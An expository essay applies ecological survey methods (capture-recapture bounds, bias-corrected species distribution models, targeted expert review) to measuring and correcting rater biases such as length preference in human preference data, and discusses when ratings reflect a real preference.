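Counting cues gives a trivial one the same weight as an important one. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used capture–recapture to bound how much value a search had missed. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism and humour. The judgements come from choices people had already made, such as votes for jokes, prizes for papers and decisions to accept a change to a program, rather than from hired raters.

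They wanted to know how much of these preferences anyone can put into words. Their programs proposed criteria, such as whether a joke misdirects the listener, and a language model scored each text on them. They compared predictions based on these scores with those of a model trained on the texts themselves. If the model trained on the texts predicts better, people may be responding to something they can't describe, or the programs may have missed criteria that people could describe.

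To limit the second possibility, Spangher and colleagues used this bound:

value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is how much the search has improved the predictions. μ is the share of proposals in the last round that nobody had made before, which estimates the chance that the next proposal will be new. Known criteria therefore account for 1 − μ of what the search tends to propose, and undiscovered ones for μ. The bound follows if the search finds the most valuable criteria first, because the undiscovered ones are then worth no more than the known ones, relative to how often the search tends to propose them. The bound would not hold if the search had missed a rare but very valuable criterion.

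One task was to predict which stories on a Reddit writing forum got the most votes. The score is the chance of ranking a popular story above an unpopular one, so guessing scores 0.5. The criteria scored 0.665. The search had added 0.015, and 36.7% of its last proposals were new, so the bound on what undiscovered criteria could add was 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009. That would bring the score to 0.674 at most, well below the full model's 0.792.

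The researchers checked the bound against seven past searches, cutting them off at 30 points and comparing the bound at each point with the search's later gains. The bound held at 18 of the 30 points, and at 13 of the 16 that came after at least three rounds. A footnote in the paper gives 30 out of 30, but the detailed results list only 18. Some of the later successes were almost guaranteed, because the researchers ended each search when its gains had levelled off.

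A harder test added criteria that other published methods had found. These improved the predictions by more than the bound allowed on 10 of 13 tasks. On the story task, the score rose from 0.665 to 0.703, about four times the increase the bound allowed. On a few tasks, the bound was zero only because the original search had gained nothing. Still, the repeats within one search were generally a poor guide to what a differently designed search would find, as one would expect if the auditors shared habits.

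Spangher and colleagues therefore pooled all the criteria before adding the bound. On average, the share of the full model's predictive power that the criteria couldn't match fell from 38% to 21%. So up to nearly half of what had seemed impossible to put into words may have been criteria that the first search missed. The full model still did better than the pooled criteria on every task, though some of its lead may come from spurious cues. On the story task, removing about 70 such cues lowered the full model's score by 0.05.

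An auditor looking for spurious cues should likewise run at least two searches of different designs. The results also depend on how the auditor decides whether two descriptions, such as "long answers" and "many paragraphs", refer to the same cue. Different rules for merging criteria often changed μ by 0.1 to 0.4, which could double the bound.

### Pooling a planned survey with chance records

Repeat visits are expensive, so ecologists often have a small, careful survey and a much larger set of chance sightings. In *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014) combined the two for 36 species of eucalypts and related trees in southeastern Australia. Surveyors had looked for every species at 32,612 sites and recorded absences as well as presences. The chance sightings averaged 764 per species and were heavily concentrated near Sydney and the coast. The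 researchers estimated that a tree near Sydney was about 10,000 times as likely to appear in those records as one in the most rugged inland areas.

Their model uses one equation for where species k grows and another for where people record it:

survey: ln λ_k(s) = α_k + β_k x(s)

chance records: ln (λ_k(s) b_k(s)) = α_k + β_k x(s) + γ_k + δ z(s)

As in Warton and colleagues' plant maps, x(s) stands for the environment at place s and z(s) for factors such as the distance to a road. The survey depends only on the first two terms, so comparing it with the chance records shows what the collectors added. Each species has its own γ_k, because people may record rare trees more eagerly than common ones, but all species share δ. If people rarely visit a valley, the number of records should fall by the same proportion for every species there.

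A little survey data can help a great deal when the environment and the bias are correlated. Along this coast, the daily temperature range changes almost exactly in step with how often people visit. We can learn which of the two explains where a tree seems to grow from a modest survey of the interior, but not from any number of chance records.

Fithian and colleagues tested the method on survey sites kept out of the training data. The table shows scores averaged over 23 species, and a score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing. Every model except the one in the last row had 1,000 survey sites for the species in question.

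| Data used | Average score |
|---|---|
| Survey of that species | 0.881 |
| Survey and chance records of that species | 0.891 |
| Surveys and chance records of all 36 species | 0.905 |
| Chance records only, with target-group background | 0.896 |

Pooling all the data gave better predictions than the survey data alone for 21 of the 23 species. The target-group method did surprisingly well without any survey data, so adding the survey data helped, but not dramatically. The assumption that the species shared the same bias was only partly right. One tree, *Eucalyptus punctata*, still had too many coastal records after the correction, though the pooled model predicted its distribution better than a model based only on its own survey data.

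### Calibrating a large preference dataset

A developer could treat ordinary preference pairs as the chance records and the few hundred slowly judged pairs, suggested earlier for testing corrections, as the survey. Suppose ordinary raters choose the longer answer in 65% of 1,000 pairs, and careful raters choose it in 55% of 500 similar pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, those rates correspond to score gaps of 0.62 and 0.20. The difference, 0.42, is the estimated bias towards length, with a standard error of about 0.11. The developer can subtract it from the scores and keep the 0.20, which reflects the extra value that careful raters found in the longer answers. This largely resolves the puzzle of the 650 longer answers, which no analysis of the original 1,000 pairs could settle.

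Calibration is easier on tasks with checkable answers. For example, raters might compare a right and a wrong solution to each of several mathematics problems. If they choose the right one 85% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter, the log-odds are 1.73 and 0.85. Half the difference, 0.44, is the effect of length, and the average, 1.29, is the effect of being right. These estimates need some caution, because a longer correct solution may also be better explained.

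Both calibrations rely on something like Fithian and colleagues' shared δ, but a bias measured on mathematics may not apply to letters of condolence. Raters may judge mathematical answers by length because the working is hard to check, whereas a short letter is easy to read in full. A developer can test this by collecting careful judgements on several kinds of task and estimating the length effect separately for each. If the estimates are similar, applying them to a kind of task that has no careful judgements is more reasonable.

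The careful judgements also have to be better than the ordinary ones. Fithian and colleagues trusted their survey partly because eucalypts are large and hard to overlook. If careful raters all liked lists, the corrected scores would still favour lists. Checked mathematics answers don't have this weakness, so it is better to use both kinds of calibration where possible.

### Choosing which labels to check

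When a developer can collect only 500 careful judgements, the choice of pairs matters. Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with sound recordings and camera-trap pictures in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*. A classifier had scored each item for the presence of a species, but it produced both false positives and false negatives, and experts could check only some of the items.

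Their method, ACORN, puts the classifier's scores into an occupancy model as uncertain evidence. It then repeats three steps:

1. For each unchecked item, estimate how much an expert's verdict would reduce uncertainty about the results that ecologists want, such as where the species lives and which conditions it prefers.
2. Send the most informative items to the expert.
3. Update the model with the verdicts.

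The researchers compared the results with those from a fully labelled dataset. ACORN came close to them on all four measures after 75 reviews per bird species, while checking the highest-scoring recordings first took 175. For camera traps, ACORN needed 50 reviews and the other method needed 125. An expert would need 217 hours per species to listen to all 1,302 ten-minute recordings, and 12.5 hours to listen to 75.

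ACORN often passed over the items whose labels were hardest to predict. A faint call may be hard to identify, but if the expert has already confirmed the species at that pond, labeling the call adds little information about where the species lives. The same is probably true of preference pairs. If the aim is to measure length bias, a careful rater's time is much better spent comparing a good short answer with a padded long one than comparing two equally long answers that are hard to tell apart.

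Nobody seems to have tested ACORN on preference data, and it would need some changes. It treats the expert's verdict as the truth, which is safer for a bird call than for a choice between two essays. It also selects unusual items, so a developer can't estimate how often the longer answer is better by averaging the verdicts, and the model has to account for how ACORN selected the items.

### Whether a preference has a fact behind it

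Whether a pond has toads doesn't depend on who is listening for them. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether preference ratings reflect a similarly fixed fact. They argue that it is reasonable to treat ratings as measurements when raters understand the question in the same way, already have stable views, and can express those views on the rating form. Many choices between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions.

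Other ratings may not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given the same reply scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% as cases where the person had no real preference, such as ratings of a routine greeting. In another 32%, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages don't show how common such ratings are overall, because they cover only contradictory ratings and the researchers classified the cases partly by the content of the conversation.

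Repeated judgements can't easily separate a missing preference from a careless mistake. In the small retest of ChatGPT answers described earlier, people preferred the same answer again 68% of the time. At least two explanations fit that figure exactly:

- People have a real preference about every pair but choose against it 20% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).
- People have a firm preference about 36% of the pairs and choose at random in the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68).

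A third judgement wouldn't help, because all three choices would match in 52% of pairs under both explanations. With four judgements, all the choices would match in 41% of pairs under the first explanation and 44% under the second. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 2,000 pairs. Ecologists have a similar difficulty when a species is much easier to detect at some sites than at others. Letting raters say they have no preference takes much less effort and can also help tell the explanations apart, though some raters with no preference will choose an answer anyway.

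People can also disagree consistently. Suppose six of ten raters always want a firm opinion on moral questions and the other four always want neutrality. The Dawid–Skene model would fit their choices perfectly by treating the six as always right and the four as always wrong. It would make the same error if the six understood "helpful" to mean informative and the four understood it to mean supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect such differences in interpretation, because each person applies their own meaning reliably. Finding these differences requires asking the raters what they think the word means.

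They also consider the reply that a richer model, such as a Bradley–Terry model with separate settings for each rater, could account for all of this. They accept that such models exist, but argue that the cases need different treatment. A developer should discard a rating with no preference behind it, rewrite a question that people understand differently, and keep a real disagreement. That seems right, and it means the choice of method depends on the task.

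| Judgement | Fact behind it | Use of repeated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a calculation, program or quotation is correct | The same for everyone | Estimate raters' error rates, and test the estimates on checked answers |
| Which explanation is easier to follow | Depends on what the reader knows | Estimate error rates among similar readers, or test what they understood |
| Whether a chatbot should take sides on a moral question | Differs between people | Estimate each person's own preference |
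| Which of two greetings is better | Often none | Look for indifference, and record a tie |

Patent law sets a common standard, yet Spangher and colleagues found that an examiner's leniency in other cases predicted whether an application would succeed better than a simple analysis of the application's text did (0.681 against at most 0.658). Leniency may predict success partly because examiners handle different kinds of inventions. Sending the same application to several examiners would show how much the outcome depends on the examiner.

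Repeated comparisons can reveal a rater's habit even when neither option is better. For example, someone who sees 50 pairs of greetings that differ only in padding and picks the padded one 40 times favours padding. Repeated counterfactual pairs can therefore measure habits in all four kinds of task. In the first, a developer can also check whether the habit leads to wrong answers. For the moral question, the developer has to decide whether the habit is a bias to remove or a taste to respect.
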